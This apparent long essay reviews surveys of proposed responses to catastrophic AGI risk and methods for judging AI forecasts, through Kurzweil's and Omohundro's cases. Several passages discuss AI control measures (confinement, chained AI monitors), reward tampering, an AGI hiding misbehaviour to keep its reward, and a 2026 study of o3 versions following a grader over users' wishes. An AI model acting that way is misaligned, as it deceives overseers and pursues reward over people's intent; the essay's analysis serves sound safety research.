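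The economist Gregory Clark's account of British horses suggests that trade may not protect the weaker party. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but after the internal combustion engine arrived, that wage no longer paid for its feed. Even AGIs that respected property rights could talk people into ruinous bargains. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integration requires someone to restrain the AGIs that never become cooperative. People could not do this for long, so the enforcers would have to be safe AGIs, and it makes more sense to work on building those AGIs first.

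Sotala and Yampolskiy are less definite about regulation. They support it despite its problems, because an arms race is one of the worst outcomes they can imagine, but they do not know which form would work. Yampolskiy and a co-author had already proposed boards like those that review medical research, with the power to restrict or ban AGI projects. But a country that breaks an agreement could gain an enormous military advantage, and AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. A LessWrong reader who commented on the survey in 2013 thought regulation pointless until somebody could monitor researchers. Goertzel and Joel Pitt had also argued that nobody can say exactly where narrow AI ends and AGI begins.

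Enhancement would help people keep up with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy find uploading, which means running a person's mind as a whole brain emulation, the most promising form. A team of trustworthy uploaded researchers who thought much faster than everyone else could gain extra years to work on safety. But AGI may arrive before uploading. Employers might also prefer to copy the workers who least mind having their copies deleted, so the values of the uploaded population would drift. And even if uploads came first, machines without a human brain's limitations would probably overtake them.

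Relinquishment is possibly the oldest response. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler called for immediate war to the death against machines. More recently, Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, although he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this possible. They know of no case in which people permanently gave up a technology with so many uses, and they dismiss all such proposals. But they give too little attention to the writer Gwern Branwen's remark that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories. This matters for regulation too, because a government that cannot find a secret AGI project may still be able to control the chips the project needs.

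### External constraints

An AGI sealed off completely would be useless to its makers, who could not even observe it, so proposals for confinement allow some contact. Yampolskiy suggested limiting it to "safe questions", which people could in principle answer without the AGI. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. Yampolskiy argued that the answer only saves time, since the researcher could have found the better cure anyway. But a researcher who always followed the AGI's advice about what to try first would let it steer the research, even if every option was available from the start.

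Other proposals would have AI systems guard AGIs. Armstrong imagined a chain in which people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checks a more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that this replaces the problem of building one trustworthy AI with that of building several. The chain is also fragile. A chain of ten links, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of working, would work only about 60 per cent of the time.

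Sotala and Yampolskiy value confinement as a first line of defence against AGIs of limited intelligence. A team that created AGI unexpectedly, with no other preparations, might use confinement software if it were cheap and ready-made. But it could also give a careless team a false sense of security and, as Muehlhauser and Salamon had also argued, confinement does not stop other developers. Sotala and Yampolskiy call themselves "somewhat cautious" about recommending work on confinement, yet their introduction lists it among the most promising medium-term options.

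### Internal constraints

An Oracle AI would only answer questions. This is close to the "tool" that Karnofsky had in mind when he criticised the Singularity Institute. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two reasons why it would not stay safe. Its owners would be tempted to let it act, as traders already did with programs that buy and sell in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each decision. And even if people formally stayed in charge, they might stop questioning its advice. Two researchers had already worried in 1992 that doctors would find it increasingly hard to overrule APACHE, a program that advises them, if following its recommendations became common practice.

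An AGI that acts freely needs safe goals. Among the top-down designs, which start from a specified ethical theory, Sotala and Yampolskiy think that only value learning properly accounts for the complexity of value. In Daniel Dewey's version, the machine starts with many utility functions that people might have and a probability for each. It revises the probabilities as it observes people, and then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

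expected value of an action = sum over all *u* of P(*u* | observations) × the expected score of its outcome under *u*

Suppose the machine calculates a 90 per cent chance that you want your garden cleared, which would be worth 10 to you, and a 10 per cent chance that you love an old tree there, in which case clearing everything would be worth −200. Clearing the garden without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11. If asking you first reduces the value by 1, it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8, so the machine asks.

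This caution helps only if your real values are among the functions the machine considers. Sotala and Yampolskiy also add a practical problem to philosophers' earlier objections to ideal preferences. Working out what everyone would want on reflection may need an impossible amount of computing power, and the machine would have to behave safely before it had finished.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are far more sceptical of bottom-up designs, which try to produce good behaviour through evolution or reward, because an AGI that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. Hall had hoped that competition would favour honest and far-sighted AGIs. They reply that parties benefit from cooperation mainly when they have similar power, and cite studies in which people who felt powerful showed less compassion for others' suffering.

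An AGI modelled on the human mind might learn human values more easily. But even a small difference from the human mind could give it undesirable values, and less humanlike designs might outcompete it. Humans also have a long record of abusing power, so even a perfect copy would not be reassuring.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Before an AGI rewrote part of itself, for example, it might have to prove that the new version would keep the same goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider this the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, and so worth attempting, but they admit that it may be impossible. Cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, but attackers have still broken the software that used them, because the proofs relied on assumptions that did not hold in practice. Respect for human values is much harder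 to define exactly than the security of a protocol.

Motivational weaknesses make an AGI easier to control without improving its values. One proposal is to give the AGI a high discount rate, so that it cares little about the distant future. If it halved the value of a reward for each day of waiting, a reward 30 days away would be worth about a billionth as much as the same reward today. The AGI would then have little reason to make long plans, although a series of short-term goals can still add up to a long-term one.

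Shulman suggested giving an AGI goals that are easy to satisfy. For example, an AGI might get 0.99 of its maximum reward as long as people leave its reward signal on, and nothing if it rebels and fails. It would then gain from rebelling only if it were more than 99 per cent sure of success. But it would also have a reason to hide any misbehaviour that might make people cut the signal.

### Hibbard's reward proposal

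One of the proposals in the survey came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who later changed his mind about it. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. He wanted machines to have unconditional love for all humans instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Hibbard warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine that simply maximised it might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

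Yudkowsky made the proposal his example of technical failure, where an AI does not work the way its makers think it does. In a passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way. If so, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Responding to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard (2006) wrote in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to maximise reward, with one particular kind of neural network.

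Hibbard eventually withdrew the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This objection is stronger than Yudkowsky's because it holds even if the machine recognises happiness perfectly. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is a philosophical failure, in which the makers succeed in building what they intended but it turns out to be the wrong thing.

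Hibbard's error was an example of a general problem with reward, which *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses as a formula. The machine maximises *d*(*u*′(*s*)), where *u*′(*s*) is the reward it should receive when the world is in state *s*, and *d* is any distortion between that reward and the one it actually receives, such as that caused by a sensor it has tampered with. If the machine can make *d* always return 1, it receives the highest possible reward regardless of what happens to the people the reward was meant to protect.

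The design that replaced the 2001 proposal has two stages, which Hibbard describes in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. First, one system only observes people and learns a model of each person's values. A second system then acts in the world, using those models to score possible futures from 0 to 1. It scores them by your present values, so it gains nothing by changing you. If it changed you so that you wanted only to lie on the floor, you might then score that life at 1, but the system would still use your present self's score, which might be 0.05.

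The design also depends heavily on "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" to talk to people on behalf of the observing system, which must not act itself. The plan for safe superhuman AI therefore assumes that someone has already built safe human-level AI.

In their discussion of reinforcement learning, Sotala and Yampolskiy report Hibbard's 2001 proposal and its retraction but leave out the argument about smiley faces. They conclude that a reinforcement-learning AGI is safe only while people can prevent it from getting its reward in unwanted ways, so they judge the approach unworkable. They list Hibbard's new design under value learning, but give it a single sentence that does not mention the surrogates, which gives readers little help in judging the design.

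Hibbard's new design won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at the 2012 conference on AGI. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he wrote that the design had been largely forgotten. But he felt vindicated because Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* recommends machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

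### Selection and slant

When Sotala posted *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* on LessWrong in November 2012, he said that it commented on the proposals "from an SI-ish point of view", meaning the Singularity Institute's. The journal article lists Sotala's affiliation with MIRI and presents the verdicts as the authors' own view, but does not repeat this caveat.

The institute's influence is clearest in the survey's premises. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that recent experiments confirm that human values are highly complex, citing Muehlhauser and Helm. They cite Muehlhauser and Salamon for the chance of AGI within a century, and Yudkowsky for the chance of a hard takeoff. All four of the cited writers worked for the institute. A reader who expects a slow takeoff would rate integration and regulation more highly than the survey does, and a reader who thinks values are easy to learn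 would worry less about training by reward.

The survey still gives a fair amount of space to critics of the institute. Sotala and Yampolskiy call Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition vaguely defined and cite five works that criticise it. They also describe the views of many people who think AGI is remote, harmless or impossible. But they mainly recommend more research into safe AGI, which was what the institute itself worked on.

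Sotala and Yampolskiy cited work on machine ethics only where it seemed relevant to AGI. They left out papers they thought too focused on narrow AI, including most discussions of the ethics of military robots. This kept a long survey manageable, but it also excluded work by people who were testing their ideas on working programs. That was a drawback in hindsight, because the general-purpose systems of the 2020s grew out of ordinary machine learning.

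The survey was out of date when it appeared. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain in a footnote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came out after they had written the paper, and that they did not have time to take proper account of it. As EA Forum's *motivation selection method* explains, Bostrom separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which influences what it wants to do. This is close to the survey's division between external and internal constraints.

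Some of Bostrom's proposals have no heading in the survey. One is domesticity, which *Superintelligence 14*, a post for an online reading group on his book, describes as giving an AI goals that limit what it wants to interfere with. Another post in the series, *Superintelligence 21*, presents Paul Christiano's alternative to giving an AI values. His "approval-directed" AI would take whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly. Of these ideas, Christiano's is perhaps the closest to how companies later trained their models.

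### The verdicts and practice in 2025 and 2026

The prediction about Oracle AI has held up well. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, but by 2025 companies were selling versions that could browse the web, write and run programs, and carry out long tasks. They did so for the reason Sotala and Yampolskiy gave, that a system that acts is more useful than one that only advises.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected reinforcement learning, but developers now use it to train models from human feedback. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and use that network's scores as the reward. The last two steps match Hibbard's 2001 proposal, with approval in place of happiness. The network that predicts preferences is also a crude form of value learning, the method that Sotala and Yampolskiy trusted most.

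*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether this kind of training can produce a model that cares about the reward itself. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained these versions further on invented documents in which the grader, which assigns the reward, favours one thing and users or developers want another. They used documents because a model that reads about its grader in a prompt may realise it is being tested. The model is seeking reward to the extent that the new beliefs change what it does.

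The versions of o3 often followed the grader. As a check on the method, the researchers tested models they had trained to exploit flaws in the reward, and these became much more sensitive to what the grader would reward. This supports part of the survey's objection, that a system trained on reward may come to pursue reward instead of what people meant it to encourage. It does not show that such a system would seize control of its reward, and customers do not use models without safety training.

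Some companies also publish the principles they want their models to follow, as in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Writing the principles is a top-down approach and training a network to follow them is a bottom-up one, so the practice is a hybrid, a category the survey covers only briefly. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought Asimov's laws too ambiguous to implement, but a language model can interpret an ambiguous sentence roughly as a person would, which no program could do in 2012.

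Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubt about bottom-up methods still applies, since a model may follow its principles in training and break them in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other values, in case training has left those values flawed. The motivational weaknesses described in the survey have the same purpose, which is to keep an AI correctable even if its goals are wrong.

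Sotala and Yampolskiy thought governments were unlikely to regulate AGI in the near future. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. California's law uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies it covers, so it doesn't have to define AGI. But both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither creates a review board that can forbid a project.

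The United States has gone further in controlling hardware, which the survey treats as part of relinquishment. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using the bottleneck Branwen described. The controls are mainly meant to keep China behind, so they may intensify the arms race that Sotala and Yampolskiy hoped regulation would prevent.

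## Tools for judging AI predictions, and five famous cases

Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdicts depend on forecasts, such as the forecast that the owners of an Oracle AI will eventually let it act. Sotala and Stuart Armstrong had already examined how far anyone should trust forecasts about AI. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, proposed tools for assessing such forecasts and tried them on predicted dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) revised the tools and applied them to five well-known predictions. The journal accepted the 2014 article within a month of receiving it, then took another year to put it online.

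### Types and methods

Armstrong and Sotala count as a prediction anything that should change what you expect of the future. This covers more than dates. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail. They sort predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give a date for some milestone, as when Turing estimated how well machines would do on his test by 2000.
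- Scenarios are conditional. If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, Hanson argued, many people will lose their jobs.
- Plans state that a certain course of action will succeed, such as building an AI by whole brain emulation.
- Issues and metastatements concern problems with an approach or with the whole field. The physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology belongs here, and so does Omohundro's claim about AI drives.

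They also list six methods people use to make predictions. With a causal model, people predict a result from known causes, as in physics. With a non-causal model, they extend a trend without explaining it, and Moore's law is the paper's standard example. Someone who takes the outside view groups several cases together and expects the next one to go the same way. People may also use philosophical arguments to try to prove AI impossible or, more usefully, to point to a problem that designers will have to solve. The remaining two methods are expert authority and non-expert authority.

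A prediction rests on expert authority when its stated arguments do not fully support it and you have to trust the expert's judgement for the rest. The term describes the support for the prediction, not the person making it. An AI researcher who publishes a complete causal model does not rely on expert authority, despite being an expert. A famous physicist who offers a hunch about AI relies on non-expert authority, because their expertise is in another field.

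Armstrong and Sotala separately labelled each dated prediction in their database "expert" or "non-expert" according to who made it. This label is easy to confuse with the method, and their comparison of the two groups depends on a spreadsheet error of that kind, as Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). In 2014 they renamed the method "expert judgement", which is just as easy to confuse with the label.

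Most predictions mix methods. For example, a researcher might predict that AI will arrive in the year when computers match the brain's speed. The year comes from Moore's law, but the assumption that speed is enough rests only on the researcher's authority.

### Finding the claim and its assumptions

The assessor first extracts a claim that events could prove wrong. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, a true statement that the system cannot prove. Lucas thought people could see that such sentences are true and machines could not. His argument puts no clear limit on what a machine can do, so Armstrong and Sotala replace it with a weaker claim, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI.

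The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala found that this argument rules out almost nothing, since it still allows a machine that beats people in every situation people will ever meet.

They know that an assessor can abuse this tool. Schopenhauer's handbook of dishonest debating begins by advising readers to stretch their opponent's claim and narrow their own. They ask assessors to look instead for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, but give no procedure for finding it. Their version of Lucas's claim shows the difficulty, since they do not say how much trouble self-reference would have to cause before it counted as "a problem".

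The next tool is to look for the predictor's unstated assumptions. Lucas compared people with a perfect logical system, but real programs do not prove everything their rules allow, and neither do people. People are also inconsistent and still function. Lucas therefore assumed that a program running on a real machine is more like an ideal logician than like a person. His supporters and critics can now debate that assumption instead of Gödel's theorem. Armstrong and Sotala warn that adding assumptions can turn a prediction into a hundred pages of special cases, and advise stopping when most parties agree on where they differ.

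Both tools usually make a prediction weaker and therefore more likely to be true.

### The counterfactual resiliency check

Non-causal models are hard to examine in this way because they state no causes. Armstrong proposed a check for them in August 2012, in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. You imagine that history had gone differently in some respect the model ignores, and ask whether the model would still have worked. LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* defines a model as flawed if, in some likely alternative history, its inputs stay the same but the predicted event happens differently, or the event stays the same but the inputs change enough to alter the forecast.

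A model can pass even if it depends on accidents. If a train is ten minutes late at one station, you might forecast that it will be late at the next. The delay may be due to chance, such as a cow on the line, but without the cow the train would have been on time at both stations, so the same method would still have given the right forecast.

Hanson's growth model does worse. He treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to estimate when the next will come and how fast it will be. He expects AI or emulated brains to cause it. If the climate had delayed farming by several thousand years, or if Europe had had little coal and had industrialised later, his forecast would be different. But there is no obvious reason why AI would then be harder or easier to build by just the amount needed to match the new forecast.

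Armstrong and Sotala use the check to show that two beliefs conflict, not to decide which is wrong. They give the example of someone who believes that the industrial revolution needed Protestantism and that Protestantism was a fluke of Martin Luther's career. That person cannot also accept Hanson's model, in which the timing of the industrial revolution was no accident.

Moore's law passes the test more easily. They found few plausible ways to break it as long as technological civilisation survived, although it may need a market economy, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. The test is also easier because the law covers only a few decades of one industry, which leaves much less room for accidents than the whole of human history does.

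The check is a good way to start a debate about a trend that someone has presented as inevitable. But judging a model this way depends on what might have happened in history, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about AI.

### When experts do well

Armstrong and Sotala would have preferred to test predictions against evidence, but nobody had built a human-level AI, so they mostly had to ask how far to trust experts. To answer that, they used research on professional judgement, particularly the psychologist James Shanteau's list of the conditions under which experts do well and badly.

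| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
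| They get feedback | They get none |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective analysis |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Feedback matters most to the quality of expert predictions. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favours people who predict dates for AI, which is that everyone expects them to make errors.

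Experts can improve their chances of predicting correctly by dividing the problem into parts or practising on related questions whose answers are soon known. They can also write down their criteria as a simple model and use its prediction, because such models often do better than the experts who designed them.

Shanteau's list describes tasks, so it doesn't help decide which of two disagreeing experts is right. Armstrong and Sotala suggest comparing the experts' track records, their willingness to make unambiguous predictions, and how rigidly they hold to a theory. They admit that the result is one subjective opinion about another, and that usually nobody can tell which expert is right.

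A non-expert's judgement gets no credit, though a non-expert may still have a good argument. To keep reputation out of the assessment, the paper advises imagining that someone else wrote the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and seeing whether your opinion of it changes.

### Grind and insight

They also distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from enough money and work, from insight, which requires a new idea. Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, gave the example of grind that you can estimate when the next Michael Bay blockbuster will come out from how long previous ones took. But he doubted that anyone could guess when someone would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

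Forecasters who extrapolate hardware trends assume that steady work will produce AI, often without showing that no new idea is needed. Like Muehlhauser and Salamon, Armstrong and Sotala made an exception for whole brain emulation, but its timing was still very uncertain. In the talk, Armstrong showed simulations by his colleague Anders Sandberg in which the likely dates for emulation covered the whole century. Armstrong's own 80 per cent range for AGI was about 5 to 100 years.

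On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean's tools and its main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

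Armstrong and Sotala had taken the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". (Both papers date it to 1885, though Riemann published it in 1859.) After 153 years without a proof, the rule of succession, applied earlier to AI, gives a chance of 14/168, or about 8 per cent, of one in the next 14 years. The proof was therefore unlikely by 2026, as they had suggested, but not so unlikely that it discredits their reasoning.

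It also supports their main point, that nobody can predict when an insight will come. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that only a few months earlier people would have dismissed such an announcement as the work of a crackpot.

The proof makes grind and insight harder to tell apart. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, and that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. If a company can get more new ideas by paying for more computing, insight is partly grind and its pace may follow a trend. The Riemann proof is a mixed example, because it seems to have also needed Alpöge's expertise. But forecasters can no longer assume that a problem that needs a new idea must wait for a person to have it.

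### The five cases

Armstrong and colleagues chose five famous predictions and classified them as follows:

| Prediction | Type | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Issues and metastatements | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical arguments |
| Searle, 1980 | Issues and metastatements, scenario | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |
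| Kurzweil, 1999 | Timelines, scenarios | Expert judgement, causal and non-causal models, philosophical arguments |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Issues and metastatements | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |

They tried to judge each prediction by what people knew when it was made, because outcomes tend to seem obvious in hindsight.

### Dartmouth

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in 1956 working on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

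Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal impressive for its time. Its organisers had built computers and programming tools, so they had direct feedback about what machines could do. They had divided the problem sensibly and knew, for example, that a machine could not simply search through every possibility. Computers were already doing calculations that had required skilled people, and nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. There was some reason for doubt, because Rochester's IBM 701 had a memory of only 73,728 bits, and anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

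They conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable prediction available but was wildly wrong. They blame the organisers' use of familiar human concepts, whose complexity is hard to notice because people handle them so easily.

The lesson is useful, but the verdict is too harsh. The organisers wrote that they thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer. Armstrong and colleagues object that nobody had completed the tasks even by 2014, but the organisers had not promised to complete them. In his talk, Armstrong went further and said they had predicted AGI, or something near it, after a few months' work.

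### Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He saw a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and expected it to continue. He also argued that computers could not handle ambiguous language, and that people recognise things using context and unconscious processes that programs lacked.

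Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient and say Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. He went wrong by pushing them too far, thinking that digital computers might be near their limit and that nothing could then be done directly to build intelligent machines. By 2014 computers had beaten the best humans at chess and *Jeopardy!*.

Armstrong and colleagues think that people in 1965 would have had good reason to ignore Dreyfus because he was an outsider contradicting the experts. They write that nothing in his background suggested expertise in theories of mind. But it is debatable whether he was an outsider, since he had written his doctorate on Husserl's account of perception and taught at MIT, one of the centres of AI research. If they had not classed him as one, they would have given him more credit using their own tools.

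### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with written instructions for answering Chinese messages. He does not know Chinese, but he follows the instructions so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that neither he nor anything else in the room understands Chinese, so a computer that follows a program does not understand Chinese either.

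This looks useless for prediction, because Searle allowed that a machine without understanding might behave exactly like a person. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked at the intuitions behind the argument and extracted three claims:

1. Philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who build AI from symbols and logic are wrong to think that their programs understand those symbols, and will not succeed that way.
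3. A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only the mind's functions.

They judged the first two correct and the third too early to call. The second is a real prediction. Programs such as SHRDLU had labels for "red" and "block" and could follow an instruction to pick up a big red block, but they could not use the ideas outside their small simulated world. The approach declined after the 1980s.

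Their support for the first claim is poor. The word "may" makes it almost impossible to disprove, and their only evidence is the move away from symbolic AI, which doesn't show that philosophy contributed anything. The third claim is still hard to score. The language models of 2026 are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, but they run as programs on ordinary chips. Whether they count for or against the prediction depends on the meaning of "brain-like", which Armstrong and colleagues never define.

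### Kurzweil's score

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He based them on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which he applied to biological evolution as well as technology.

Armstrong and colleagues tested Kurzweil's law against counterfactuals. A meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. They concluded that the law was almost certainly wrong, although they had introduced this check to find disagreements, not to rule models out. The law did much better when limited to computing, where Kurzweil was an expert. They mistakenly wrote that Moore's law had even survived a change "from transistors to GPUs", though GPUs are made of transistors.

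To measure Kurzweil's record, they divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list, so nobody could pick the easy ones. Everyone assessed at least ten statements, and one volunteer assessed all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

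| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues add the first two shares and report that 42 per cent were correct, or 48 per cent if you leave out the assessments that nobody could classify. They call the result impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But they had nothing to compare it with, such as the score of another well-informed person writing in 1999. Many of the 172 statements also depend on the same growth in computing power, so they are not independent tests.

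Kurzweil rated himself far higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 89 of 108 predictions as "entirely correct" and 13 as "essentially correct", a total of 94 per cent. By contrast, The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post that announced the volunteers' results, suggested that the gap arose partly because Kurzweil and Armstrong had divided the text into predictions differently, and partly because a sentence of the form "X is Y" might mean that X is always, usually or only sometimes Y.

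The gap led Armstrong and colleagues to distrust Kurzweil's judgement, since he seemed to learn little from feedback. They still trusted his model of exponential growth in computing, which they thought the score had validated. Kurzweil did worse in a later test. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, published in 2020, Armstrong had volunteers assess 105 statements from the same book, and they judged more than half strongly wrong. Computers had continued to improve, so a sound trend in computing was evidently not enough to predict how people would live with them twenty years later.

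### Omohundro's drives

Armstrong and colleagues divide Omohundro's thesis about AI drives into two claims. The weak claim is that an AI of generic design *could* develop these drives even if nobody programmed them in, which Armstrong and colleagues consider nearly certain for the reasons Omohundro gave. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely *would* develop them, which depends on assumptions Omohundro had not defended.

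Human behavior gives one reason to doubt Omohundro's claim. Many people turn down powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. If an AI could have any motive a human can have, the claim requires either that most advanced AIs will differ from these people or that these people would change if they became superintelligent. Omohundro gave no evidence for either.

He also expected an AI to turn its goals into a utility function, because an agent that does not act as if it had one can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again, and has lost £3. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people also have inconsistent preferences but rarely lose money this way repeatedly. An AI might reasonably accept small losses. It might also avoid adopting a strict utility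 function because doing so could permanently leave out something it valued. The pressure to become consistent is strong mainly where rivals are looking for weaknesses to exploit.

The strong claim also requires that real AIs have goals simple enough for one description to fit nearly all of them, and that they pursue power however much this harms others. Even if these assumptions are false, Armstrong and colleagues think the thesis is useful as a simplified model, much as economists use supply and demand. Designers can then explain how their own system differs from this model. Armstrong therefore recommended in his talk that AGI programmers should have to convince moderate sceptics that their design is safe.

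This is the best analysis of the five, because it tells a critic exactly what to dispute. The evidence at the end is much weaker. Armstrong and colleagues argue that critics keep proposing easy ways to make AI safe, that the people who warn of the danger have found a flaw every time, and that any new objection is therefore probably wrong too. But this argument lets the people who warn of the danger judge whether their critics' objections have failed. One of the two examples is Karnofsky's critique, and Muehlhauser had admitted that the institute had not written clear answers even to the critique's mistaken points.

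### How far the tools decide the verdict

The assessor has the most freedom in the first step, choosing which claim to test. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala drew from the Chinese room argument the prediction that a project based on modified human brains was more likely than one based on algorithms to produce something that *seemed conscious*. The 2014 version predicted instead that a project with brain-like parts was more likely to *succeed*. A chatbot that talks convincingly about its feelings would count against the 2012 version, while a dull but capable one would count only against the 2014 version.

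Armstrong and colleagues also treated Dartmouth and Dreyfus unequally. In his talk, Armstrong added "using 1965 AI approaches" to Dreyfus's claim that computers cannot handle ambiguity, and called the result both reasonable and true. A similar caveat would make almost any failed claim of impossibility true. The Dartmouth organisers had put their own qualifications in the text and got no credit for them. If Armstrong and colleagues had read both documents by the same standard, the contrast between the reliable-looking experts who failed and the outsider who succeeded would have been much smaller.

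They rely on that contrast in their conclusion, where they admit that the tools provide "only weak evidence". They also conclude that predictions based on models are better than those based on expert intuition. Research on expert judgement supports this, but the five cases hardly do, because Dreyfus, whom they praise most, had no model, and they chose all five predictions for their fame.

The volunteers who scored Kurzweil's predictions had much less freedom, because other people had fixed the list of statements and its order. In the other four cases, Armstrong and colleagues chose and judged the claims themselves, knowing what had happened since. They could have asked a second group to extract the claims separately, which would have shown how much the choice of claims depended on the reader.

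The tools push every assessor towards less confidence by leading them to narrow the claim, find assumptions that might be false and discount the expert. That is a sound correction for a field full of confident predictions, but it also makes cautious predictions look good. "AI drives could emerge" passes easily because it excludes almost nothing, although by Armstrong and Sotala's own definition a prediction has to change what you expect.

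## Ninety-five predicted dates for human-level AI, and an error in the analysis

Research on expert judgement had given Armstrong and Sotala reason to expect that predictions of when human-level AI will arrive would be poor. In the second half of their 2012 paper, they checked this against dates that people had published since 1950. Their best-known result, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, comes from a misread spreadsheet column. Most of their other results do not depend on that column.

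### Turning statements into dates

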